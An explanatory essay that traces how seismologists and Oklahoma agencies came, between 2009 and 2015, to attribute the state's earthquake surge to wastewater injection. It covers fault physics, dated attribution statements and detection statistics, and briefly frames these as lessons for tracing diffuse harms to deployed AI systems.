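# How long it took to blame wastewater injection for Oklahoma's earthquakes, and what that implies for tracing harms to deployed AI systems

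## What happened in Oklahoma, and what was already known about injection and earthquakes?

Oklahoma lies far from the edges of the tectonic plates, and for most of its recorded history it had few earthquakes. The US Geological Survey (USGS) catalogue lists 40 of magnitude 3 or greater in the state from 1975 through 2008, a little more than one a year. The annual number began to climb in 2009 and reached about 900 in 2015. Seismologists now attribute most of the increase to wastewater injection, in which companies pump the salty water that comes up with oil and gas into deep disposal wells. The state's geological survey came to that view in April 2015.

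Oklahoma's earthquakes are a well-documented example of a diffuse harm, which is spread over many people or places and has many possible sources. Any single case looks like one that would have happened anyway. Several harms that people attribute to deployed AI systems also fit this description. Suicide and youth unemployment both existed long before chatbots, so a death after months of conversation with one, or a graduate without job offers, doesn't by itself establish the cause. The Oklahoma record shows, with dates, how investigators got from the first unusual data to a stated cause. They had decent instruments, and the physics was already decades old.

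### Disposal wells, fracturing and the three agencies

Oil and gas wells in Oklahoma bring up large amounts of brine. Operators separate it and send it down disposal wells into porous rock far below any drinking water. Most of it goes into the Arbuckle Group, a formation of limestone and dolostone that rests on the crystalline basement. The Arbuckle in central and northern Oklahoma takes in water without any pumping pressure at the wellhead, which made it attractive for disposal (Murray, Brooks and colleagues, 2023, *Oklahoma’s coordinated response to more than a decade of elevated seismicity*). Operators put more than 400 million barrels into it in 2011. Injection there peaked in March 2015 at about 16 million cubic metres a month, according to the Oklahoma Corporation Commission's *Oklahoma’s efforts to limit powerful earthquakes receives national recognition* (2024). That is roughly 100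 million barrels, or three times the average monthly rate of 2011. A state spokesman told The Independent that some individual wells took 50,000 barrels a day or more.

Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, is different from wastewater disposal. An operator forces fluid into a section of a production well at high pressure to crack the surrounding rock so that oil or gas can flow, then moves on to the next section. Disposal at one well can go on for decades. Fracturing does produce earthquakes, but nearly all are too small to feel. *Injection-Induced Earthquakes* (Ellsworth, 2013), a review by a USGS seismologist, put the largest known earthquake from fracturing at magnitude 3.6, after more than 100,000 wells had been fractured. Disposal wells posed the larger risk. Public discussion often confused the two, and in January 2015 Insurance Journal's *More Earthquakes in Oklahoma in 2014 than in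 Past 30 Years* (2015) was still reporting suspicion of fracking.

The USGS is the federal government's earthquake-science agency. The Oklahoma Geological Survey (OGS), a state research agency on the University of Oklahoma's campus in Norman, runs the state's seismic network. Its charge includes promoting "the wise use of Oklahoma's natural resources" (Oklahoma Geological Survey, 2026). The Oklahoma Corporation Commission (OCC), also a state agency, regulates oil and gas. It decides on applications for disposal wells and can cut their volumes or shut them. The two geological surveys can publish findings and give advice, but they do not control the wells.

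### The count

Seismologists compare years by counting earthquakes of magnitude 3 or greater (M3+), which people can often feel. Ellsworth cites an estimate that the probability of missing one in the central and eastern United States has been near zero for decades. The rise after 2009 therefore cannot have been caused by the extra seismometers that scientists installed at about the same time.

| Year | M3+ earthquakes in Oklahoma | Multiple of the 1975–2008 average |
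|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 2009 | 20 | 17 |
| 2010 | 43 | 37 |
| 2011 | 64 | 54 |
| 2012 | 35 | 30 |
| 2013 | 109 | 93 |
| 2014 | 579 | 492 |
| 2015 | 901 | 766 |
| 2016 | 619 | 526 |
| 2017 | 302 | 257 |
| 2018 | 195 | 166 |
| 2019 | 65 | 55 |
| 2020 | 39 | 33 |
| 2021 | 29 | 25 |

The counts for 2009 and for 2015 onwards come from Murray and colleagues, most of whom work for the OGS or the OCC. The counts for 2008 and for 2010 to 2013 come from the USGS's annual tally. The 2014 count comes from *The Oklahoma Geological Survey Statewide Seismic Network*, which describes the network that now reports automatically to the national catalogue.

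Other totals have been published. For 2014, the USGS first gave 567. For 2015, OU Daily attributes a count of 887 to the USGS, while the OGS has used 903. The totals differ partly because the two surveys calculate magnitudes differently, so an earthquake near a threshold can fall on either side of it. The effect is larger at higher magnitudes. For 2014, the OGS reported six earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more and the USGS reported 14, according to Insurance Journal's *Oklahoma, U.S. Differ in Earthquake Calculations* (2015). The baseline varies too, from the 1.2 a year used in the table to the "about two" that both surveys usually quote for slightly different periods. The 2015 count is about 450 times normal with the higher baseline and 766 times normal with the lower one, so the increase is clear either way.

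The rise in Oklahoma was interrupted in 2012, when the count fell by almost half, and someone looking at the data that December could have believed the worst was over. Earthquakes also increased in other states, although Oklahoma came to have most of them. The USGS counted 1,010 M3+ earthquakes across the central and eastern United States in 2015, about nine in ten of them in Oklahoma. The average for the whole region in 1973–2008 was 25 a year.

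The numbers have fallen further since 2021. Murray and colleagues had counted 12 by mid-October 2022 and projected 17 for that year. The Oklahoma Geological Survey's *Oklahoma Seismicity Bulletin, May 2025* (2025) listed two, that year's June issue listed one, the September issue listed three, and the issues for January, July, August, October, November and December listed none. But large earthquakes have not stopped altogether. One of magnitude 5.1 struck near Prague, Oklahoma, in 2024.

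Late on 5 November 2011, local time, an earthquake near Prague, a small town east of Oklahoma City, destroyed 14 homes and injured two people. It also damaged Benedictine Hall, a historic building at St. Gregory's University in Shawnee, and people felt it as far away as Chicago. The USGS first gave its magnitude as 5.6 and raised that to 5.7 in 2016, so both numbers appear in the literature. It was the largest earthquake on record in Oklahoma until one of magnitude 5.8 hit Pawnee in September 2016. The damage was light for an earthquake of that size. Ellsworth points out that one of the same magnitude killed more than 1,500 people in San Salvador in 1986, where fragile buildings stood close to the source.

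### How added water moves a fault

An induced earthquake is one that human activity triggers, even if the energy it releases was stored naturally. Most of the energy released in the larger Oklahoma earthquakes was natural. Strain builds up in the crust over very long periods, even in the middle of continents, and many faults are so close to slipping that a small disturbance is enough to trigger an earthquake.

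A fault stays locked as long as the shear stress on it (the stress pushing its two sides past each other) remains below a critical value:

critical shear stress = friction × (normal stress − fluid pressure) + cohesion

Normal stress clamps the two sides together. Fluid pressure, from water in the pores and cracks of the rock, pushes them apart, so it has a minus sign. The friction coefficient is between 0.6 and 1.0 for almost all rocks. Cohesion, the strength the surface would have with no clamping at all, is small enough at these depths to leave out.

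A fault about four kilometres down might have a normal stress of 100 megapascals (MPa), a fluid pressure of 40 MPa and a friction coefficient of 0.6, using round numbers for illustration. Its critical shear stress is then 0.6 × (100 − 40) = 36 MPa. If the actual shear stress is 35.5 MPa, the fault holds. If injection then raises the fluid pressure by 1 MPa, about the pressure under 100 metres of water, the critical value drops to 0.6 × (100 − 41) = 35.4 MPa. This is less than the actual shear stress, so the fault slips. A neighbouring fault with the same normal stress, fluid pressure and friction but only 25 MPa of shear stress would need more than 18 MPa of extra fluid pressure before it slipped.

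So the same volume of water can be harmless in one place and destructive in another, depending on how near failure the local faults already are. Consistent with this, Ellsworth reports that most of the roughly 30,000 wastewater disposal wells in the United States have no detected earthquakes within tens of kilometres. Even water poured in without pumping can cause earthquakes. If the rock started out with low fluid pressure and its faults were already near failure, raising the water level is enough to make them slip.

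Pressure takes time to spread through rock and can travel a long way, so an earthquake may occur years after injection begins, or after it ends, and many kilometres from the well. Ellsworth also states that seismological methods cannot tell a man-made earthquake from a natural one.

### What Denver and Rangely had already established

This physics was already known in 2009. In 1961 the Rocky Mountain Arsenal, a defence plant northeast of Denver, drilled a well 3.6 kilometres deep to dispose of hazardous chemicals. Routine injection began in March 1962. Within several months residents were reporting earthquakes, and 13 of magnitude 4 or larger had struck by the time injection stopped in February 1966. The three largest came in 1967, including one of magnitude 4.8 that did minor structural damage, and by then the earthquakes had spread as far as 10 kilometres from the well. Hydrologists later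 modelled the spread as a front of raised pressure, 3.2 MPa above normal, moving outward through an old system of faults. Earthquake activity declined but continued for two more decades.

The Denver evidence was strong, but it rested on timing and location. At Rangely, an oil field in northwestern Colorado, the USGS could experiment. Chevron had been injecting water there since 1957 to push out more oil, and part of the field was producing earthquakes. The company let USGS scientists control the pressure in that part. They measured the friction of rock samples in the laboratory and the stresses in the ground, then used the equation above to predict that earthquakes would need a fluid pressure of 25.7 MPa. Between 1969 and 1973 they took the field through two cycles of injection and withdrawal. Earthquakes increased when the pressure was above the predicted value and decreased when it was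 below. When the team let water flow back out in May 1973, the earthquakes stopped within a day.

The Rangely experiment is about as good as evidence for a mechanism gets. The scientists predicted the pressure above which earthquakes would occur, then moved the pressure above and below it, and earthquake activity rose and fell accordingly. The experiment was so convincing because, unusually, the scientists knew the stress, friction and pressure at the depth where the earthquakes began and could operate the wells themselves.

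By the 1990s federal engineers were planning for induced earthquakes. At Paradox Valley in southwestern Colorado, the US Bureau of Reclamation injects brine into a deep well to keep salt out of the Dolores River. A local seismic network began recording there in 1985, before the bureau drilled the well, and in the eleven years to June 1996 it found only three natural earthquakes within 15 kilometres. Test injections from 1991 onwards set off hundreds, and identifying the cause did not take a long inquiry because the network had already measured the natural rate. The bureau still could not fully control the induced earthquakes. In January 2013, more than 15 years into regular operation, a magnitude 3.9 earthquake eight kilometres from the well shook the town of Paradox.

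The US Environmental Protection Agency also had a report on the subject, *Earthquake Hazard Associated with Deep Well Injection*, which the seismologists Nicholson and Wesson wrote for the agency and the USGS published in 1990. The agency regulates injection wells under the Safe Drinking Water Act, either directly or through state agencies. The act is meant to keep waste out of drinking water, and in 2013 Ellsworth found that the federal rules still took no account of pressure reaching faults in the basement rock. Operators had to report little more than their monthly volumes and average pressures, which was usually too little information to apply the equation to a particular fault.

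### Detection and the two kinds of attribution

In 2009, Oklahoma scientists knew how injection could cause earthquakes, but they had very little of the local information needed to tell whether it was causing these ones. Answering that question required several judgements, each based on different evidence.

Detection means showing that a harm has become more frequent than chance can explain, without identifying the cause. It takes a reliable count and a baseline rate, the frequency of the harm before the suspected activity grew. The two surveys reported a detection in May 2014 in a joint statement, USGS's *Record Number of Oklahoma Tremors Raises Possibility of Damaging Earthquakes*. They counted 183 M3+ earthquakes in about six and a half months and said the change was "not due to typical, random fluctuations", a finding that doesn't depend on any data about wells. They went beyond detection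 by calling wastewater disposal "a likely contributing factor", but they did not call injection the main cause.

General attribution is the judgement that an activity causes a rise in a type of harm across a population or region. The Oklahoma Geological Survey made this kind of judgement in April 2015, when it said that injection had very likely triggered most of the recent earthquakes in central and north-central Oklahoma. A person can accept that judgement without knowing which earthquakes injection triggered or which company's water was responsible.

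Specific attribution is the judgement that a particular well, product or company caused a particular event. The first prominent attempt came in 2013, when the seismologist Katie Keranen and colleagues linked the Prague earthquake to nearby disposal wells, though they called it only "potentially" induced. A few months later, Ellsworth saw no consensus yet on its origin. The attempt came two years before the state's general judgement, so a specific claim can be published first even though it is usually harder to prove. A regulator cutting injection volumes across several counties can act on general attribution, but a homeowner in Prague suing over a fallen chimney has to link that one earthquake to a particular operator's well.

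## How many years passed before injection was officially blamed?

The Oklahoma Geological Survey took 6.3 years, counting from January 2009, to state that wastewater injection had very likely triggered most of the state's recent earthquakes. Three years earlier, federal scientists had called the rise in earthquakes across the middle of the country "almost certainly man-made". Either date could mark the end of the attribution lag, the time between the first clear rise in a harm and a stated judgement of its cause. But the two groups were judging different sets of earthquakes, and in 2012 the federal scientists had not yet stated in writing that injection was the mechanism.

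### 2012: "almost certainly man-made"

A few days after the Prague earthquake of November 2011, William Ellsworth of the USGS told reporters that injection could trigger earthquakes of magnitude 5. He said in Claims Journal's *Experts* (2011) that it was still an open question how much larger they might get.

By March 2012 Ellsworth and his colleagues had posted an abstract for a Seismological Society of America meeting in San Diego. They had counted M3+ earthquakes in a region roughly between Ohio and Utah. *Study ties oil, gas production to Midwest quakes* (Ritter, 2012), an Associated Press report, gives the region's average as 21 a year from 1970 to 2000 and 29 a year from 2001 to 2008. The counts for 2009, 2010 and 2011 were 50, 87 and 134. The abstract, quoted at length in *Seismologists see big increase in small* (2012), describes a natural change of this size as unprecedented outside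 volcanic areas or the aftermath of a large earthquake, and so concludes that the increase was "almost certainly man-made". But the scientists added that it "remains to be determined" how the changes related to new extraction methods or to the rate of oil and gas production.

Ellsworth went further in his talk on 18 April. According to Lester in *Increase in magnitude 3+ earthquakes likely caused by oil and gas production*, he told the meeting that pushing wastewater deep underground appeared to be triggering earthquakes. This was more than a private opinion, since the USGS also directed readers of its website to a post by David Hayes, deputy secretary of the Interior Department, about the findings. Still, the written judgement gave an Oklahoma regulator little to act on, because it covered a dozen or so states and named no single practice.

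Austin Holland, the state seismologist at the OGS, called the federal work an "interesting hypothesis". He told Ritter that good earthquake records for the region covered only a few decades, while natural cycles could last tens of thousands of years, so nobody could rule out a natural cause. Rowena Lohman, a geophysicist at Cornell University, thought the federal result made sense.

The OGS acknowledged that year that oil and gas operations might have triggered some earthquakes, but thought it "unlikely that all of the earthquakes can be attributed to human activities", as the Los Angeles Times' *Oklahoma quakes linked to fracking-wastewater disposal wells* later reported. Taken literally, that statement would still be true if injection had caused nine in ten of them.

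### 2013: disagreement over Prague

The first peer-reviewed paper to link Oklahoma's largest earthquake to injection appeared in *Geology* on 26 March 2013. In *Potentially induced earthquakes in Oklahoma, USA*, Keranen, Savage and colleagues (2013) linked the Prague sequence to injection wells about 200 metres from the fault that slipped first. They did not say whether injection caused the state's other earthquakes.

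The OGS had posted its own statement three days earlier, arguing that the Prague earthquakes were natural. Holland said in News 9's *OU Prof's Man-Made Earthquake Theory Gains National Attention* (2013) that they were "completely consistent with naturally occurring earthquakes". Keranen and Holland, who worked in the same building at the University of Oklahoma, differed partly over who had to prove what. Holland explained in Popular Science's *Study* that because Oklahoma has natural earthquakes, scientists could start by assuming that these were natural too and drop the assumption once they had enough data against it. Keranen and her colleagues did not start from that assumption.

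Holland's view mattered to regulators. In May, KGOU (2013) reported that the Oklahoma Corporation Commission relied on OGS analysis when considering new rules, and that a commission spokesman pointed to the lack of consensus among researchers.

Ellsworth's review in *Science* that July was more cautious than the abstract from 15 months earlier, which had the same lead author. In the review, Ellsworth described human-induced earthquakes as "suspected to be partially responsible" for the increase in the midcontinent. The difference may be because a review for *Science* has to reflect what the whole field accepts. Whatever the reason, official wording did not get steadily firmer as evidence came in.

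The two surveys first jointly raised a possible human cause on 22 October 2013, when USGS's *Earthquake Swarm Continues in Central Oklahoma* (2013) reported that random fluctuation did not seem to explain the increase in earthquakes and that a contributing factor "may be from activities such as wastewater disposal". Mike Soraghan, a reporter covering the subject for an energy news service, thought this was the closest any state official had come to calling the earthquakes induced. He searched for coverage in Oklahoma's general newspapers and television news and found none, according to *Oklahoma geologists have warning about* (2013). The OGS's *Earthquake Research* page lists the agency's public statements but omits this one.

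### 2014 and 2015: from a contributing factor to the main cause

In March 2014 the USGS publicised a study of how one Prague earthquake may have triggered the next. Its release, *2011 Oklahoma Induced Earthquake May Have Triggered Larger Quake*, calls the first shock, of magnitude 5.0, "human-induced" without qualification. On 5 May the USGS and the OGS issued a joint statement that was more cautious about the overall increase of several hundred earthquakes, describing injection only as "a likely contributing factor".

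The OGS could also be quicker to link an earthquake to a single well. On 23 September 2013 a magnitude 3.4 earthquake damaged homes in Love County, near the Texas border. Less than six months later, *Potential Case of Induced Seismicity from a Water Disposal Well* (Holland, 2014) reported that one disposal well might have caused it. The OGS found it harder to attribute the statewide increase to injection because the increase was so large. At a public meeting in June 2014, Holland, Darold and Keller (2014, *Recent Earthquakes*) told residents that no documented case of induced earthquakes anywhere had come close to Oklahoma's rate or to the 25,000 square kilometres affected. They also asked why the earthquakes had started only now, when operators had used the same technology for 60 years. Even so, they thought disposal wells contributed more than fracking did.

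On 21 April 2015, Holland and OGS interim director Richard Andrews signed the statement usually treated as the end of the delay. The Los Angeles Times reported that they judged it "very likely" that disposal wells had triggered most of the state's recent earthquakes, especially those in central and north-central Oklahoma. *Fracking not to blame for Oklahoma earthquakes* (Kramer, 2015) notes, from the same statement, that hydraulic fracturing accounts for only a small percentage of the wastewater. The state's energy and environment cabinet launched a website presenting the evidence the same day, so acceptance extended beyond the OGS.

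Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Wines (2015) wrote in the New York Times article *Oklahoma Recognizes Role of Drilling in Earthquakes* that the state was "abandoning years of official skepticism". Walker (2015), who had blogged about the joint warning of 2014, thought the OGS had merely "reiterated" a view it already held. The wording supports Wines, because a likely contributing factor might explain only a tenth of the earthquakes, whereas the new statement covered more than half of them and was made with more confidence.

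Federal wording became firmer in the same months. The USGS issued its own report on 23 April, and in June *Increasing seismicity in the U. S. midcontinent* (Ellsworth, Llenos and colleagues, 2015) described the regional increase in earthquakes as "principally driven by injection of wastewater".

### The lags from January 2009

The table counts from 1 January 2009. The last column gives the approximate number of M3+ earthquakes in Oklahoma between then and each statement.

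| Date | Who | Judgement | Which earthquakes | Lag in years | M3+ so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 April 2012 | USGS scientists | "almost certainly man-made"; mechanism open in the abstract | US midcontinent | 3.3 | 140 |
| 26 March 2013 | Keranen and colleagues | "potentially" induced by injection | Prague sequence | 4.2 | 180 |
| 22 October 2013 | USGS and OGS | injection "may be" a contributing factor | central Oklahoma | 4.8 | over 200 |
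| 5 May 2014 | USGS and OGS | injection "a likely contributing factor" | Oklahoma | 5.3 | 400 |
| 21 April 2015 | OGS | injection "very likely" triggered the majority | Oklahoma, mainly central and north-central | 6.3 | 1,100 |

Most of these counts are estimates, because the statements came partway through a year. The last count adds the annual totals through 2014 to an estimate for the first 111 days of 2015, based on that year's average of 2.4 earthquakes a day (E&E News, *Okla. shaking jumped 50% in 2015*, 2016). At the old rate of 1.2 a year, the state would have had about eight M3+ earthquakes over the whole period.

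The 4.2-year figure, unlike the others, is for a specific attribution. Keranen and her colleagues attributed one earthquake sequence to injection, and a reader could have accepted that while believing that the rest of the swarm was natural. Federal scientists first made a general attribution after 3.3 years, and the state made its own after 6.3. The federal figure is generous because it counts a judgement that was published without a mechanism and covered much more than Oklahoma. The state figure is a better measure of when the evidence became usable inside the state, because the regulator took its scientific advice from the OGS. A few people at the OGS privately suspected injection as early as 2010, but they did not publish their suspicions, so these do not count as an attribution.

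### What happened during the delay

The federal talk of April 2012 came slightly past the middle of the 6.3 years, but only about one in eight of the eventual 1,100 earthquakes had struck by then. Some 900 struck in the last year and a half, after the first joint statement. Residents reported feeling 967 earthquakes in 2014 alone, including those below magnitude 3, according to *Seismicity Rates in Oklahoma*.

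The Prague earthquake, which did the worst damage, struck five months before Ellsworth's talk, so even the shortest of these lags was too long for a warning to reach anyone there. Besides destroying homes and injuring two people, the earthquake buckled a federal highway, according to Columbia University's *Wastewater Injection Spurred Biggest Earthquake Yet, Says Study*. Most sources report 14 homes destroyed, but Popular Science reports six destroyed and another 14 damaged.

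Later earthquakes, up to April 2015, did less damage. Two earthquakes of magnitude 4.4 and 4.2 knocked objects off shelves east of Oklahoma City on 16 April 2013, three weeks after the *Geology* paper. The Love County earthquake that September brought down a chimney, broke a window and damaged about five brick façades. It also cracked drywall and caused other cosmetic damage in perhaps 15 to 20 homes. Stronger shocks were becoming more common. *Efforts to monitor and characterize the recent increasing seismicity in central Oklahoma* (McNamara, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2015) reports 17 of magnitude 4 or larger in 2014. The state's largest earthquake struck Pawnee in September 2016, more than a year after the OGS had named the cause.

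The number of earthquakes in each interval is an upper limit on how many an earlier statement could have prevented. Wells could have stayed open after injection was blamed, and the Denver earthquakes of the 1960s continued long after the arsenal stopped injecting.

### Other places to start the clock

The January 2009 starting date was chosen with hindsight, since nobody could have known then that Oklahoma would have 20 M3+ earthquakes that year instead of one or two. Counting from the end of 2009, when the year's total was known, shortens every lag by a year and reduces the state's to 5.3 years. Other starting dates change the lags much more.

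| Start | To the USGS talk, April 2012 | To the Prague paper, March 2013 | To the OGS statement, April 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection begins near Prague, about 1993 | about 18 years | about 19 years | about 21 years |
| Mild midcontinent rise begins, January 2001 | 11.3 | 12.2 | 14.3 |
| Oklahoma rise begins, January 2009 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| First magnitude 4 earthquake near the Prague wells, early 2010 | about 2 | about 3 | about 5 |
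| Prague earthquake, 6 November 2011 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 3.5 |

A start date and an end date can be paired only if they concern the same harm in the same place, which rules out several of these cells. The 2001 rise, for example, was real, but Ellsworth's team traced it to an area along the border between Colorado and New Mexico where companies had begun producing methane at about that time. Oklahoma was still having its usual one or two M3+ earthquakes a year, so charging the OGS with a 14-year delay would mean blaming it for missing something that had not yet happened in its state. For the midcontinent as a whole, 11.3 years is a fair figure, although the early increase was only from 21 earthquakes a year to 29.

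Keranen and colleagues found that injection near Prague had gone on for 18 years before the earthquake. In the wider area, it went back to 1955, according to Popular Science. But those 18 years are how long the harm took to appear, and investigators could not have blamed injection for earthquakes that had not yet happened. Ellsworth found that the area had only a few earthquakes below magnitude 2 until a magnitude 4.1 earthquake struck near the wells in early 2010.

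The long wait made the later attribution harder. Public Radio Tulsa's *State Impact Report* (2013) explained that seismologists judging whether injection had caused an earthquake usually looked for one within months of the start of pumping. By that test, the Prague wells would have looked safe for nearly two decades. After the damaging earthquake, independent scientists took only 1.4 years to publish a case against particular wells. The state took more than twice as long to accept injection as the main cause of its recent earthquakes, and because that conclusion was about the majority of them, it left open whether injection had caused the Prague earthquake.

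## How soon could the statistics have shown that something had changed?

Oklahoma recorded 20 earthquakes of magnitude 3 or higher in 2009, when one or two a year was normal. By the end of that year, standard statistics were enough to show that the rate had risen, although the strength of the evidence depended on how an analyst treated aftershocks and how large an area they counted earthquakes over.

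### A test that ignores aftershocks

If earthquakes strike independently of each other at an average rate of m a year, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly k of them in one year:

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

At Oklahoma's baseline rate of about 1.2 earthquakes a year, the chance of a year with none is 30%, and the chance of a year with exactly one is 36%. The chance of four or more is 3.4%, so a year with four would pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. That threshold is fairly lenient, since an analyst who applied it every year from 1975 to 2008 would expect about one false alarm. The chance of 20 or more earthquakes in a year is about five in a billion billion.

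That last figure is not literally accurate, because the Poisson calculation assumes earthquakes are independent, but one earthquake can trigger others. A natural earthquake of magnitude 5 might set off several M3+ aftershocks within weeks, which the calculation would treat as separate coincidences. *Identifying potentially induced seismicity and assessing statistical significance in Oklahoma and California* (McClure, Gibson and colleagues, 2016) therefore uses a model that allows for extra year-to-year variation in earthquake counts, and checks it against 531 areas of California that had earthquakes but no wastewater disposal.

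A rough correction is to remove the aftershocks before counting. *Estimating Spatially Varying Event Rates with a Change Point using Bayesian Statistics* (Gupta and Baker, 2017) did this for Oklahoma's M3+ earthquakes from 1974 to 2015, which cut the count by 38%, from 1,708 to 1,051. Removing the same share from the 20 earthquakes in 2009 would leave about 12, and the chance of 12 or more at the old rate is about 6 in a billion. The right share is uncertain, partly because Gupta and Baker had to use settings developed for California. But even if only five of the 20 had been independent, the chance of five or more at the old rate would still be below 1%.

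### A model with aftershocks in it

Seismologists often prefer to keep the aftershocks and model them. The usual tool is the epidemic-type aftershock sequence (ETAS) model, which the statistician Yosihiko Ogata developed in the 1980s. *Increased earthquake rate prior to mainshocks* (2023) explains the analogy with an epidemic. Background earthquakes are like people who bring an infection into a region, and aftershocks are like the people they infect, who can infect others in turn. The expected rate of earthquakes at time t is

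λ(t) = μ + Σ K e^(α(Mᵢ − M_c)) / (t − tᵢ + c)^p

where:

- μ is the background rate, the number of earthquakes a day that no earlier earthquake triggered.
- Σ adds up the contributions of all earlier earthquakes, each with its own time tᵢ and magnitude Mᵢ.
- K is the aftershock productivity. Doubling it doubles the expected number of direct aftershocks from every earthquake.
- α sets how much more productive a large earthquake is than a small one, and M_c is the smallest magnitude included, here 3.
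- c and p set how quickly the aftershocks die away.

When the model is fitted to Oklahoma's earthquakes of 2009–2011, the background rate is 0.046 M3+ earthquakes a day, or about one every three weeks. One day after a magnitude 5 earthquake, its direct aftershocks add about 0.76 a day, and after ten days they add less than 0.09. The model can therefore account for a burst of earthquakes after a large shock without any change in its parameters.

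In *Modeling earthquake rate changes in Oklahoma and Arkansas*, USGS seismologists Llenos and Michael (2013) used the model to test whether the Oklahoma increase was more than such a burst. They first fitted one set of parameters to the whole period from 1975 to November 2011. If the model fit well, the gaps between earthquakes would be random after adjusting for the rate it predicted at each moment. Instead, long and short gaps came in streaks, a pattern with a probability of 0.0009 if the model were right. Another common test, which uses only the overall distribution of gaps, did not detect a problem. Most of the earthquakes came from the later years and dominated that distribution, so the test was poorly suited to detecting the change.

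They then fitted the model only to the years up to 2008 and ran it forward. It predicted three earthquakes for 2009–2011, and 100 occurred. (The annual counts give 127, but the catalogue used here was preliminary and stopped in November 2011.) In simulations with the earlier parameters, the chance of 15 or more earthquakes was under 0.1%. Separate sets of parameters for the years before and after the start of 2009 each fitted well. *Nonstationary ETAS models for nonstandard earthquakes* (2014) calls this kind of comparison a two-stage model and tests for a change by choosing between one set of parameters and two.

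To find out what had changed, Llenos and Michael kept some parameters at their earlier values and refitted the others. They compared the results using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that falls as the fit improves and rises with each extra parameter. A lower score is better, and a difference of about 2 is significant at the 5% level.

| What could change after 2008 | Background rate μ (a day) | Productivity K | AIC |
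|---|---|---|---|
| μ only | 0.095 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 672.1 |
| K only | 0.003 | 0.015 | 517.8 |
| μ and K | 0.040 | 0.009 | 491.8 |
| All five parameters | 0.046 | 0.018 | 492.4 |

In the best model, both μ and K change. The background rate rises to about 13 times its earlier value of 0.003 a day, so aftershocks alone cannot account for the increase in earthquakes. They do account for a good part of it, since 47.5% of the earthquakes in 2009–2011 were more likely than not triggered by an earlier one.

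The three-against-100 comparison has a weakness. The fitted K before 2009 was 3 × 10⁻¹⁷, effectively zero, so the model treated every earlier earthquake as independent, and running it forward was little different from the Poisson test. The model was fitted to only about 40 earthquakes and might have missed a natural tendency to produce aftershocks. To check this, Llenos and Michael applied the aftershock parameters from 2009–2011 to the earlier years and let only the background rate vary. The fit got worse, and in simulations the later parameters had less than a 0.1% chance of producing so few earthquakes before 2009. This check is more convincing because it uses the period with enough data to measure how aftershocks behave.

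The size of the change in K is less certain, because the error ranges for K before and after 2009 overlap, and the estimate could be too high if the background rate was varying after 2009. The conclusion that some parameters changed does not depend on the exact value of K.

### Arkansas, where swarms were already common

The test was easy in Oklahoma because earthquakes had been rare there. It was harder in central Arkansas, which had a history of natural swarms, or clusters of earthquakes without one dominant shock. A swarm that began near the town of Enola in 1982 included more than 30,000 earthquakes in three years, all below magnitude 4.5. Another in 2001 included 2,500 in two months. Natural movements of fluid underground may have caused both. Wastewater injection began in the area in April 2009, and new swarms followed near the towns of Guy and Greenbrier in 2010 and 2011.

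The seismic network in Arkansas recorded smaller earthquakes reliably, so Llenos and Michael could use a threshold of magnitude 2.2. Fitted to 1982–2008 and run forward, the model predicted 243 earthquakes, and 529 occurred. That is about twice the prediction, compared with 33 times in Oklahoma. Yet simulations with the same parameters had less than a 0.1% chance of producing even 25 earthquakes. The two results are consistent because the prediction of 243 includes the aftershocks expected from the earthquakes that actually struck, including new swarms, whereas the simulations generated their own earthquakes from the low earlier background rate. An analyst who looked only at the ratio could have mistaken the Arkansas increase for an ordinary active period.

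As in Oklahoma, the fit after 2008 required a higher background rate and higher aftershock productivity. A direct comparison of the Enola swarms of the 1980s with the Guy–Greenbrier swarms gave the same result. Seismologists had usually explained natural swarms by changes in the background rate alone. Llenos and Michael knew of no natural swarm with a change in productivity, so they suggested that such a change might be a sign of human activity. They also found that earthquakes within six kilometres of an active well tended to occur closer to one another than earlier, later or more distant ones did. Both findings are clues about cause, but two regions are too few to make either a reliable test, and Llenos and Michael warned that ETAS parameters vary widely from place to place.

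### How many years of data does a detection need?

The waiting time for a detection depends mainly on the baseline rate and on how far the rate rises. Let B be the baseline number of events a year and R the ratio of the new rate to the old one. Over T years, an unchanged rate gives an average of BT events with a standard deviation of √(BT). A one-sided 5% test raises the alarm when the count exceeds BT + 1.645√(BT). At the new rate, the average is RBT and the standard deviation is √(RBT). To have a 90% chance of passing the threshold, the new average has to lie 1.282 of its own standard deviations above it:

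RBT − 1.282√(RBT) = BT + 1.645√(BT)

Solving for T gives

T ≈ (1.645 + 1.282√R)² / (B(R − 1)²)

For Oklahoma in 2009, with B = 1.2 and R = 17, the numerator is 48 and the denominator is 307, so T is 0.16 years, or about two months. A doubling of the earthquake rate would have taken about ten years to detect. The table gives other cases. Its second column is for a region that starts with 29 earthquakes a year, the midcontinent's average for 2001–2008.

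| New rate ÷ old rate | Wait if B = 1.2 | Wait if B = 29 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 2 months | 2 days |
| 5 | 13 months | 16 days |
| 2 | 10 years | 5 months |
| 1.5 | 34 years | 17 months |

If injection had raised Oklahoma's rate by only half, to about two earthquakes a year, an analyst who started in 2009 would probably still not have enough data to detect the change. For the same percentage increase, doubling the baseline rate halves the wait. The size of the increase matters more, because halving a small percentage increase roughly quadruples the wait. A common harm such as suicide has a high baseline, but any increase could be so slight that detecting it would still take a long time.

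The formula is only a rough guide when counts are small. Over two months, Oklahoma's old rate gives an average of 0.2 earthquakes and the 5% threshold is 0.9, so a single earthquake would exceed it. But the true chance of at least one earthquake at that rate is about 17%, not 5%. An exact Poisson calculation requires two earthquakes and lengthens the wait to about ten weeks. Even then, the second earthquake could be an aftershock of the first, so a careful analyst would want more.

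Clustering lengthens the wait further. If the variance of the counts is k times the Poisson value, T is k times as long. In a simple model where each earthquake triggers half an aftershock on average, the variance is about four times the Poisson value, and more if large earthquakes trigger many more aftershocks than small ones. A fourfold increase would lengthen Oklahoma's wait from two months to about seven and a half. Detection would slip past the first year only if clustering raised the variance more than sixfold. The formula also assumes a known baseline, a sudden change and a single planned test. Someone who checked every month would need a stricter threshold to avoid frequent false alarms.

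### Where to draw the boundary

Oklahoma's earthquake count rose about 17-fold in 2009, while the count for the whole midcontinent rose from an average of 29 a year to 50. By the Poisson test, the chance of 50 or more at the old midcontinent rate is about 1 in 4,000. That is still good evidence, but it is far weaker than the Oklahoma result, because the other states added many ordinary earthquakes and only about 2 of the 21 extra ones. The formula gives a wait of nine months for the midcontinent, compared with two for Oklahoma.

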